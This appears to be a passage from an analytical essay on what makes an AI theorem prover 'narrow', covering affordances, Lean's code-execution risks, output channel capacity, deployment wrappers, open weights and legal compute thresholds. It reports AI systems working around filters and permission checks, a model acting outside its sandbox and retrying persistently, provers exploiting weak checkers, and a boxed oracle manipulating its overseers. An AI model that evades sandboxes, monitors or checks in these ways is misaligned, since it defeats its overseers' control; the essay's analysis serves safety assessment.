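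A model also has affordances during training. A model that learns from a fixed collection of text affects almost nothing while it learns, but in reinforcement learning, the model's attempts must be sent to another system to be scored. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems in every round, so Lean had to process up to 8,192 pieces of model-written code per round, long before the prover's release. Sharkey and colleagues recommend auditing this kind of training for the same reason they recommend auditing deployment.

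### A ladder of actions

The provers described so far differ mainly in how far they go up the following ladder.

1. Choosing a tactic. AlphaProof works this way. With a fixed menu of 50 tactics there would be 50 possible actions, but many tactics take an argument, such as the `a + b + 1` in `use a + b + 1`, so even here the prover writes short pieces of text.
2. Writing a whole Lean file. This adds definitions, commands, new tactics and comments. Lean ignores the comments, but a person who opens the file may read them.
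3. Searching a library. Information now flows into the system as well as out. Rethlas, an agent described in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, searches about 13.6 million mathematical statements taken from research papers. While it was working on a 2014 problem in commutative algebra, the search turned up a technical result that became a key part of the proof. If another organisation runs the search engine, every query also leaves the system.
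4. Running programs in a shell. A shell takes typed commands, so the system can start any program it has permission to run, and it can leave files behind for a later session.
5. Using the open internet. The system can now contact machines that its operator doesn't control, and it can read text that nobody has vetted. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a model with no skill at attacking computers might acquire some from documentation placed in its prompt. A web page can supply the same documentation.
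6. Starting other agents. A limit on one agent no longer limits the whole system. If an agent may make 28 tool calls and can start 300 copies of itself with the same allowance, the copies can make 8,400. Rethlas starts several subagents when its first attempts fail, and gives each a different plan for the proof. An assessor needs to know whether such copies have the same permissions as the original.
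7. Addressing a human reader. People can install software, spend money and change the system's permissions. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal that researchers read. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access.

The order is only approximate. A system at any step can have human readers, and an ordinary chatbot has millions of them but no shell. A shell on a sealed machine may pose less risk than a comment in a Lean file that an engineer reads and acts on.

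### Why "it only writes Lean" is a weak limit

A prover that only writes Lean may belong above the bottom of the ladder, where systems only make moves in a game, because Lean is also a programming language that can be used to print text or write files. The Lean Language Reference's *IO* describes Lean as "a pure functional programming language", which means that a function only computes a value from its inputs and changes nothing else. To produce these effects, a programmer writes an IO (input/output) action, which describes the effect and does nothing until something runs it.

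Processing a file written in the Lean language can be enough to run code in it. According to *Additional Conveniences*, part of the textbook *Functional Programming in Lean*, the command `#eval` executes an IO action along with its side effects. In the textbook's harmless example, a countdown from three that ends in "Blast off!" appears in the editor as soon as Lean reaches the line. Lean also reruns the action whenever it refreshes the information it shows the user, so an action that writes to files may do so at unpredictable times.

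Tactics are programs too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that they "can perform arbitrary actions when run", and that building a library written by a determined attacker can compromise the user's computer. No later check on that computer could then be trusted. The kernel doesn't prevent this, because it checks the finished proof after the tactics that built it have already run.

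The same page distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or compromise the system. It advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, but gives no example of a prover attacking anyone's computer.

For the highest-risk cases, such as competitions with large prizes, it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted code. Comparator then checks an exported copy of the proof against the trusted statement outside the sandbox, much as volunteers did with the Riemann proof. This process still assumes that the sandbox is safe.

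A prover that writes Lean has the same action space wherever Lean processes the file, but its affordances, meaning what it can affect by writing the file, depend on the setting. On a mathematician's laptop with no isolation, the file can change whatever the mathematician's own account can change. In a container that has no network and that the operator deletes after each check, the file can do little except waste computing time, as long as it can't escape the container. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild of the Riemann proof ran on an isolated machine with no network connection.

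A developer could instead shrink the action space by accepting only a fixed list of tactics and rejecting `#eval` and other commands. A system that "only writes Lean" would then be closer to as limited as that phrase suggests. But some proofs would probably become longer or impossible for the system to find, because people normally write new tactics to handle repetitive arguments.

### How much information leaves

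Another way to measure a system's outlet is to count the bits that pass through it. If someone outside can distinguish *n* possible outputs, each output carries at most log₂ *n* bits. A verdict of "proved" or "not proved" therefore carries at most 1 bit.

It carries less if people can guess the answer in advance. When the chance of "proved" is *p*, the average information in a verdict is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

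AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it tried. At that rate, a verdict carries about 0.17 bits on average.

| What leaves the system | Distinguishable outputs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, released at a fixed time | 2 | 1 bit |
| One verdict within an hour, with the second at which a proof arrived | 3,601 | 11.8 bits |
| Verdicts on 353 problems, all released together | 2³⁵³ | 353 bits |
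| The Riemann proof files | About 2 to the power 1.9 billion | About 1.9 billion bits |

In the second row, a proof can arrive during any one of 3,600 seconds or not at all, so the channel can carry nearly twelve bits instead of the one it appears to carry. The operator can limit it to one bit by holding every verdict until the hour is up.

The limit of 353 bits is too high for a prover with a sound checker. Such a prover can withhold a proof it has found, but it can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. If it can prove only nine of the problems, it can reveal or withhold each proof, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns, or nine bits.

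For the last row, International Business Times gives the size of the Riemann archive as roughly 239 million bytes, or about 1.9 billion bits. That is only about 14 bytes for each of the 17 million lines, which is short for Lean code, so the figure may be the compressed size. The limit holds either way, because a file that someone can reconstruct from 1.9 billion bits contains no more information than that.

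A file can be far larger than the information it contains. The exported proof takes up more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO, which is about 257 times the size of the archive. The independent rebuild reproduced it byte for byte, so it adds nothing to what is already in the source files, Lean and Mathlib. The 76,000-line compact version shows that the source files could be smaller too.

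Size is an even worse measure of danger. A 20-character password fits in 160 bits, and a single bit can do great harm if it determines whether faulty control software goes live at a power station. By contrast, most of the Riemann archive's 1.9 billion bits go only to programs that check the proof. A low limit is still useful. Nine bits can't carry a working program or a stolen document, although they could identify one message from a list of 512 that the sender and receiver already share.

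### An oracle that outputs only proofs

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines oracle AI, a powerful system that is kept in a box and affects the world only by answering questions. One of the main risks it discusses is that a capable oracle might use its answers to persuade or mislead the person asking.

A long-standing proposal for removing that risk is to accept only machine-checked proofs as answers. A person writes a formal statement, the system searches for a proof in a sealed environment, and a checker releases the proof only if it is valid. Flattery and rhetoric cannot affect the checker's result. In the strictest version, the checker keeps the proof and releases only the verdict, so no one reads anything the system wrote.

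The design still depends on the sandbox and the checker, and DeepSeek's false passes show that a checking program can fail even when the kernel is sound. Someone also has to state the right theorem, and most questions people would like to ask a powerful AI, such as how to prevent a war or cure a disease, have no formal statement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, criticizes this kind of restriction in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that the first group to build a very powerful AI would need to use it to stop every other group from building one that destroys the world. He says nobody has named a task that is strong enough to do this but weak enough to be safe. He also denies that any output people could check before using it would be enough. For an oracle that only outputs proofs, the objection is that no one knows of a theorem whose proof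 would stop a reckless competitor.

The mathematical results of 2026 show that a system restricted to proofs can produce valuable work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming it. AlphaProof Nexus, which can edit only marked parts of one Lean file, settled questions that had been open for decades.

Yudkowsky's own objection still holds, because he was asking for much more than valuable mathematics. International Business Times notes that the Riemann Hypothesis has no immediate practical applications and that its proof would not change how online banking or encryption works. Claude also wasn't acting as an oracle when it helped find the proof. Alpöge worked with it for about six weeks and steered its research, so the result doesn't show what Claude would have achieved if it had been limited to submitting proofs.

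Software verification is a better example of how a proof-only system could matter outside mathematics. A proof that a hospital's software never reveals one patient's records to another would be useful even to someone who distrusted the prover. EasyProver already completes nearly all the tasks in two benchmarks of software correctness. Yudkowsky could correctly object that secure hospitals don't prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. An assessor who only has to decide whether a particular prover is safe to run doesn't need to answer this objection, because it is about relying on proof-only systems to save the world.

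A more practical difficulty is that people want to understand a proof as well as have one. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as calling the Riemann proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but adding that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein wrote his guide to the argument with help from three AI systems, which meant reading prose they had produced. A strict oracle would have refused that help, so users who want to understand a proof have a reason to move towards the top of the ladder.

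### Seed-Prover 1.5 and Numina-Lean-Agent

Seed-Prover 1.5 looks narrow at first. Its developers chose a short list of tools, and the model can't add to it by asking.

Python is a general programming language, so it gives the system more possible actions than are apparent from its list of tools. A script written to test a claim on small numbers could also read files or contact a server if the environment permitted it. The cap of 28 tool calls does little to limit what the system can do, because a single script can repeat an operation a million times. An assessor can't classify the system from the names of its tools and has to know what the Python and Lean processes can access.

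In an ordinary installation, Numina-Lean-Agent is far from narrow, because it is built on Claude Code, which can edit files and run commands. When it worked with two human experts on the Brascamp–Lieb theorem, its outputs reached people as well as programs.

Suppose an operator runs both systems in identical containers, with no network, a local copy of the theorem search, and a rule that only checked proofs may leave. Both can then affect the same things, the container and the operator's stock of proofs, so an assessor who classifies by affordances must put them in the same class. If the operator instead runs Seed-Prover's scripts on an unprotected server, the dedicated prover can affect more than the other system.

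Equal affordances don't make the systems equally safe if the container has a flaw. Claude, which Anthropic trained for general programming, may be much better than the other system at noticing and using the flaw. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the two systems have similar contextual capabilities but may differ in their absolute and reachable ones.

### Adding tools in an afternoon

One objection to this definition is that affordances are too easy to change. A programmer can connect a prover to a shell in an afternoon, and it is then no longer the system that an assessor classified as narrow. Li and colleagues turned a general model into a strong Lean prover with a harness and no further training, and another harness could turn the same model into an email assistant.

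Developers also have good reasons to add tools. Letson and colleagues found that repeated feedback was the dominant factor in performance on gaps from real Lean projects. Systems that received Lean's error messages and tried again, up to 16 times, did better than models that submitted separate attempts without feedback. A prover limited to a single attempt is much less useful, so its operator will be tempted to loosen the limit.

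More tools don't always improve performance. On FormalQualBench, Claude Code proved four of the 23 theorems without extra tools and three with extra tools connected through a standard interface. Codex went from five to three when given both extra tools and written instructions for using them. These counts are too small to show that the additions hurt performance, but they suggest that connecting a tool is easier than getting a system to use it well.

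The usual reply to the objection is that assessors should count affordances that could easily be added as well as those already in place. Reachable capabilities, as Sharkey and colleagues define them, cover affordances that a system could obtain for itself, such as a web browser that a prover installs through a shell, but not a shell that an operator decides to add next week. For operator changes like this, the framework recommends an audit before the change takes effect.

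An assessor who also wants to count operators' additions has to specify who could make them and with how much effort. One workable rule would be to include anything that a person with legitimate access could add within a day without retraining the model. Under this rule, the assessor would consider additions by anyone for Goedel-Prover-V2, since anyone can download its weights, but only additions by people at Google DeepMind for AlphaProof.

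The rule also needs to take account of the model. Connecting Claude to a shell lets it do much more, but connecting AlphaGeometry's language model to one would accomplish nothing, because its 757-token vocabulary is for geometry and it has never learned a shell command. If the assessor keeps relaxing the limit on cost, however, the rule will eventually count everything the model could do with any tools, which is its absolute capability. The definition would then no longer be about affordances, and the assessor would again have to study the model and its training.

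### Applying the four tests

An assessor can use records to check much of this definition before the system runs. Network rules, file permissions, tool lists and container settings all exist by then, and the operator has them even when another company trained the model. The records must cover both the harness and the environment where Lean processes the files, and they should list who or what reads the output.

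The definition's main weakness is that a small change can expand what a system is able to do. For example, one line in a settings file can open a network connection. To address this, the operator logs every change and reassesses the system whenever a new tool is added. This works when one organisation runs the system, but not for downloadable weights, because the developer never learns what other people have connected to them.

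The definition is useful for predicting effects outside the task that require a connection. Predictions are much less certain when a person reads the output, because permission settings don't limit what a reader might do. The definition also applies only to the present set-up, so it can't be used to predict how the same model would behave with more access.

The wording of the definition determines whether a developer can satisfy it merely on paper. A developer can easily claim that a system "only writes Lean", and this can be true even if the system is able to delete its user's files. An assessor can test the claim that a system "runs in a container with no network, and only checked proofs leave", for example by running a harmless program inside the container that tries to connect to an outside address.

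## Narrow by deployment wrapper

A deployment wrapper is the full set of limits an operator places around a model, such as running it in a sealed container. By this definition, a system is narrow if its wrapper confines the model to one task, however broad the model itself is. For example, a company could put Claude behind a web page that accepts a Lean statement and returns a checked proof. That service would count as a narrow theorem prover, even though the same model drafts emails elsewhere.

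### The parts of a wrapper

For this imaginary proof service, the wrapper might have seven parts.

- The stated purpose is the company's description of the service as a tool for proving theorems in Lean.
- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the company places before every user's request, such as "Work only on Lean proofs".
- Permissions are software settings that determine which files the model can change and which tools it can call.
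- Filters are programs, often smaller AI models, that read requests and answers and block some of them.
- The sandbox is the sealed environment where Lean processes the model's files.
- The interface is the web page, which has a box for a formal statement and none for conversation.
- The terms of use are a contract in which customers agree to use the service only for mathematics.

The stated purpose and the terms of use work only if people respect them, and the system prompt works only if the model follows it. Permissions, filters, the sandbox and the interface are software, so they work without anyone's cooperation, although they can have flaws.

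Wrappers can also sit inside other wrappers. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) describes an architecture in which the system under assessment may be an agent that already has its own harness and guardrails. If someone adds another layer of checks, the whole combination becomes the system to assess. In Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, Anthropic can filter Claude's inputs and outputs, Claude Code has its own permission settings, the Numina team added tools, and the user decides what the computer it runs on can access. An assessor has to say which of these layers "narrow" covers.

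### Having no means, and being held back

A prover cannot send email if nothing connects its outputs to a mail server. If that connection exists, the prover can send email unless something stops each attempt, such as an instruction, a filter or the model's own training. Both kinds of prover might send no email for a year, and their records would look the same.

The undated blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that has no means because its only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". The system can only label pictures, however capable the model inside it is. As with the dam in the discussion of affordances, this is reassuring only because nothing important depends on the label.

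A deployment wrapper can still make a large difference to how a system behaves. After a security incident involving its agents, OpenAI tested unreleased models and reported that their tendency to compromise computer infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (quoted in CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, 2026).

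That is evidence that a wrapper can greatly change behaviour without new weights. But "can drop" describes a favourable case, and we can't tell from a ratio how often the behaviour remains. If a model misbehaved in one run out of ten, a hundredfold drop would still leave one in a thousand. By the same figure, someone who removes the wrapper could make the behaviour a hundred times more common.

### The case for judging the system in its setting

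The main argument for this definition is that harm depends on how people use an output. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) illustrates this with phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself can be ordinary, such as a note that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to open a file. The harmful part is in the file, which the attacker never has to show the model, so the only sure way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that, with a few exceptions, a safety question has no answer until someone specifies the setting.

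The same problem arises in Lean when someone gives Leanstral a translated program and asks whether it can overflow. The Lean file is identical whether it comes from the program's maintainer, who would use the answer to fix the program, or from an attacker, who might use it to crash someone's server. A company that runs Leanstral only on its own code, and lets only its own engineers see the results, has removed much of the danger without changing the model.

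Participants in a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation similarly agreed that the degree of harm depends on context, though they disagreed about how to define safety (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). In one of their examples, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse, and they think it is weaker for accidents and for systems that exploit flaws in their reward. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in any setting, so it makes sense to train models to refuse to produce them.

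Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also gives less support to wrappers than it may seem to. The defences they recommend are mostly at the places where attackers use a model's output, such as email scanners and lists of blocked websites, which are outside both the wrapper and the model. A filter that checks one request at a time has the same problem as the model, because the request doesn't include the malicious attachment. A company that hosts a model can, however, look back over hundreds of requests from the same account. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this much easier than building safety into the model, but in 2024 they found little reliable evidence of how well it worked.

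*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) starts from a similar premise. Following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, it holds that claims about a program's safety mean nothing without the context in which the program runs. But it suggests that, for many safety-critical uses, engineers should avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models that they can analyse. Someone can therefore believe that safety depends on context and still prefer a model with narrow abilities to a general one in a wrapper.

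In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. He thinks blanket statements that rule out either are unhelpful. His position fits the provers. An operator can add an axiom audit to any model's harness, but if a model learned in training to exploit weak checkers, a new harness won't remove that habit.

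### The same weights without the wrapper

The wrapper is separate from the weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. That includes the developer, a thief who copied the file, and, if the developer has published the weights, the public.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is available to the public, and its safeguards block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. During training, Anthropic also made a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

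Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what an ordinary user would experience. An assessor of a wrapped prover has the same choice. Results from the wrapped system describe what customers can get from it today but may underestimate what a thief or an employee could do with the weights.

Fable 5.1's safeguards don't make it narrow, because they block a few kinds of task and leave everything else available. A wrapper makes a system narrow only if it allows one task and blocks the rest. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so an assessor can't assume that a theorem prover built on it is unable to find software flaws just because the model has cybersecurity safeguards.

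A wrapper may also fail while it is still in place. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around filters or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to a hundred cases per million outputs.

### OpenAI's unit distance model

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The problem is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly distance 1 apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found an arrangement that does slightly better, and he conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs is at most

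*n*^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. A group of outside mathematicians checked the model's proof.

OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, though someone who knew it only for this result might have taken it for a specialist in mathematics. The company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a harness for searching through proof strategies. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI used to test the model.

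OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that a model acted outside its sandbox during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored limited access under monitoring.

The model's run-time task was narrow while it worked on the Erdős problems, but OpenAI's staff later gave the same general-purpose model other work. The proof could not have ruled this out, because it only established a fact about points in the plane.

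The episode also complicates the distinction between having no means and being held back. Engineers build a sandbox to take away the means, but if it has a flaw, the means exist and the system only has to find them. OpenAI says that earlier models usually stopped when they ran into such limits, whereas this one often kept trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting past a limit, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

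1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% in ten attempts and about 63% in a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model can learn from its failures or repeat the same one. The calculation still shows why an unchanged sandbox that contained one model for months might not contain a more persistent one.

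OpenAI draws a different lesson from the episode, arguing that limited, monitored use revealed behaviour that its tests before deployment had missed. Restricted access, monitoring and the ability to switch the model off were parts of the wrapper that still worked when the sandbox failed.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let it continue after a false alarm. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. By 20 July, "several weeks" after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention since.

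This is a good argument for introducing a new model gradually. The evidence that the new safeguards are enough is weaker, because it covers only several weeks of limited use and OpenAI itself decided which incidents were serious. OpenAI also notes that the replays could not recreate the original conditions exactly. It had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the wrapper. Even a perfect monitor wouldn't make the system narrow, because it would catch unwanted actions during any task rather than confine the model to one.

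### Downloaded weights and hosted models

Mistral AI offers free access to Leanstral 1.5 through its own service and also publishes the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. The information page for the weights, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, adds that users must not violate other people's rights. Neither the licence nor this condition restricts the model to proofs, and Mistral AI invites users on the page to give the model "any coding task".

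Users of Mistral's service need an account and a key, which Mistral can withdraw. People who download the weights run the model on their own server. The suggested command splits the model across four processors, which requires powerful hardware, though users could rent it. The page also supplies a settings file that users can copy and edit to select the system prompt and set a time limit for shell commands. One option, which Mistral marks with the warning "be careful!", makes the agent apply its changes without asking for approval.

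The table compares Leanstral's downloaded weights with a model that people can reach only through its developer's service, such as Claude.

| Part of the wrapper | Model reached only through a service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Limits nothing by itself | Limits nothing by itself |
| System prompt | Developer can add one that users can't remove | User writes it |
| Permissions | Developer sets them for tools it hosts | User sets them |
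| Filters | Developer can check every request and answer | User can remove them |
| Sandbox | Developer controls it only where it runs the tools | User decides whether to have one |
| Interface | Developer can offer a single fixed one | User can build another |
| Terms of use | Developer can close an account | Developer can sue but will rarely learn of a breach |

A hosted model can run commands outside a hosted sandbox. In an ordinary installation of Claude Code, for example, the weights stay with Anthropic but the commands run on the user's computer.

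*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can easily disable safeguards that developers ship with open weights, and reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to remove safeguards. Some developers try to build resistance to such removal into the weights themselves, but researchers have reversed these techniques by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

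Most users will never try to remove a model's safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many lack the skill or incentive to do so, and that the concern is with highly motivated attackers. A mathematician who downloads Leanstral to finish a proof has no reason to change the default settings. Sensible defaults can therefore still prevent accidents, but they offer little protection against someone who wants the model for another purpose.

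Publishing weights is also irreversible. After the security incident that led to its tests with the ChatGPT harness, OpenAI (2026) "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" an internal research prototype. Mistral could do the same with its own copies of Leanstral but not with anyone else's. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the safety margin for open-weight models must be set differently because most safeguards applied during deployment are unavailable after release.

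A model with open weights can still have a binding wrapper if someone other than the user controls it. Suppose a university runs Leanstral on its own server, with no network connection and a web page that accepts only Lean statements. Only the university's administrators can change this setup, so for students the system is about as narrow as the imaginary proof service built on Claude. But a student with enough hardware can download the same weights and run them at home. An assessor could reasonably call the university's service narrow, but the label would not apply to Leanstral itself.

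### Applying the four tests

This is the easiest of the four definitions to document. As with affordances, the records exist before the system runs, and one operator can usually supply the prompt, filter settings, terms of use and permissions.

Operators don't always specify what a system includes or how it will be deployed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to review Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not secretly pursue its own aims. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. The company said the argument covered "internal deployment" but did not fully specify which teams would use the model, for what purposes and under what oversight.

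The wrapper is also the easiest part of a system to change, since an operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that changes to prompts, tools or the way people work with a system can alter its risks. It also lists model updates outside the system owner's control as a problem. For example, the developer of a hosted model may replace it with a more persistent one while the prompt, permissions and paperwork stay the same. The university in the earlier example can avoid this problem by continuing to use the same file of weights.

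This definition predicts how a system will behave outside its task only when the wrapper removes the system's means of doing anything else. If the wrapper instead relies on instructions and filters, the prediction depends on how reliably the model follows the instructions and the filters catch exceptions. The prediction doesn't apply to someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without the wrapper.

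A developer can write a stated purpose and terms of use without changing the system, so these parts of the wrapper do badly on the last test, which is whether the label is hard to earn on paper alone. Laws that rely on a system's "intended purpose" give such documents legal force. Permissions and sandboxes are harder to fake if an outsider can inspect them while the system is running. For the proof service built on Claude, an assessor would want the exact model version, a copy of the settings, a list of the people who can change them, and an agreement that the classification lapses when the settings change.

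## How laws and draft treaties draw the line

Lawmakers rarely define narrow AI. They define general-purpose AI and attach duties to it, and those duties do not apply to systems outside the definition. Whether a theorem prover legally counts as narrow therefore depends mostly on how broadly the law defines general-purpose AI.

Two laws already draw such a line. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers only the developers of the largest models. Two other texts have no legal force but define their terms fairly carefully. The *International AI Safety Report* defines general-purpose AI to set its scope. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation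 of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty that would limit AI training worldwide.

### What makes a model general-purpose

Under Article 3(63) of the AI Act, a general-purpose model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". This is a test of ability and uses none of the four definitions of "narrow". The article mentions large amounts of training data, but only as a typical feature. The definition applies regardless of how the provider places the model on the market, so offering Claude through a web page for Lean proofs would not change its classification.

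Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of the most advanced models can argue that their model poses no "systemic risk", but the Commission won't accept a wrapper of safeguards around the model as a reason. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

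SB 53 combines three criteria. In the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI legislation, a foundation model must meet all of them:

- "Trained on a broad data set." This is a definition by training distribution. The clause doesn't specify which stages of training count.
- "Designed for generality of output." This comes closest to a definition by objective, since it concerns what the developer meant the model to do.
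- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks." This concerns ability, but a looser kind than in the AI Act, because it covers what the model could become as well as what it can do now.

A model that fails any one of the three clauses is not a foundation model. The developer of a theorem prover could most easily avoid the classification through the design clause, because the developer holds most of the evidence about what it designed the model to do. The prover's training reward and documentation would both indicate that it was designed for proofs.

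The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, calls a model general-purpose if it can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It calls a system general-purpose if it runs on such a model or on a specialised model "derived from a general-purpose model". The definition sets no minimum or maximum amount of specialised training for the derived model, so a theorem prover derived from a general-purpose model counts as general-purpose whether that training lasted a day or a year.

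The interim edition also treats AI as general-purpose if it performs many tasks within one domain, such as structural biology. One of its examples is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. By the same reasoning, a model that could write proofs, find counterexamples and translate textbooks into Lean might be general-purpose even if it had learned only mathematics.

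Such a broad definition places no burden on developers, because it only determines which systems the contributors reviewed. They left out narrow AI because they had limited time, and they note that narrow systems can lead to biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical advice.

### Training compute as a substitute for ability

A developer can't easily apply a test of ability before training a model. The European Commission considers it infeasible to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must perform. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this. Both therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large language models that use every weight to process every token, the Commission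 gives the approximation

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion weights and 17 trillion training tokens would reach about 10²³ FLOP.

| Text | Compute above | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The Commission presumes that the model is general-purpose |
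| AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | A general-purpose model presumptively has systemic risk |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" |
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

The EU's 10²³ threshold is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data. The Commission's eight reference models range from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. A draft of the guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its smaller reference models were research projects by non-commercial groups and so did not represent the models it wanted to cover.

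The language requirement is a crude form of the definition by action space, since it depends on what the model outputs. The Commission justifies it by saying that models can use language to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". It counts code as text, so a model that writes only Lean meets the requirement. A chess program that outputs only moves does not meet it, however much compute its developers use.

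Compute does well on one of the four tests for a definition, because an assessor can determine it from records before the system is used. Developers plan large training runs in advance, and the guidelines allow an error of 30% in the estimate. Compute does much worse at predicting what a system can do outside its task, because a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a system that only plays chess. Low compute does not show that a system is narrow either, since AlphaGeometry's language model and a small chatbot both fall far below every threshold in the table. AlphaGeometry's model has about 150 million weights, and even if each of its 100 million training proofs ran to 1,000 tokens, one pass over them would take only about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

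Fixed compute limits also weaken over time, as the American limits on computer exports did in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would be enough to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Their treaty would restrict research into more efficient training to slow this trend. It would also let the head of its technical authority change a limit immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's governing council, would both have to agree to keep the change for longer.

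California has a slower procedure. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and send the legislature any recommended changes. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

### Exceptions for specialised models

The European Commission uses its compute test as a presumption, which evidence of a model's abilities can overturn. A model above the compute threshold is not general-purpose if it can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, and a model below it is general-purpose if it has broad abilities. The Commission's one-sentence summary of the test omits the exception for narrow models, so a developer who read only the summary would conclude that every large language model is covered.

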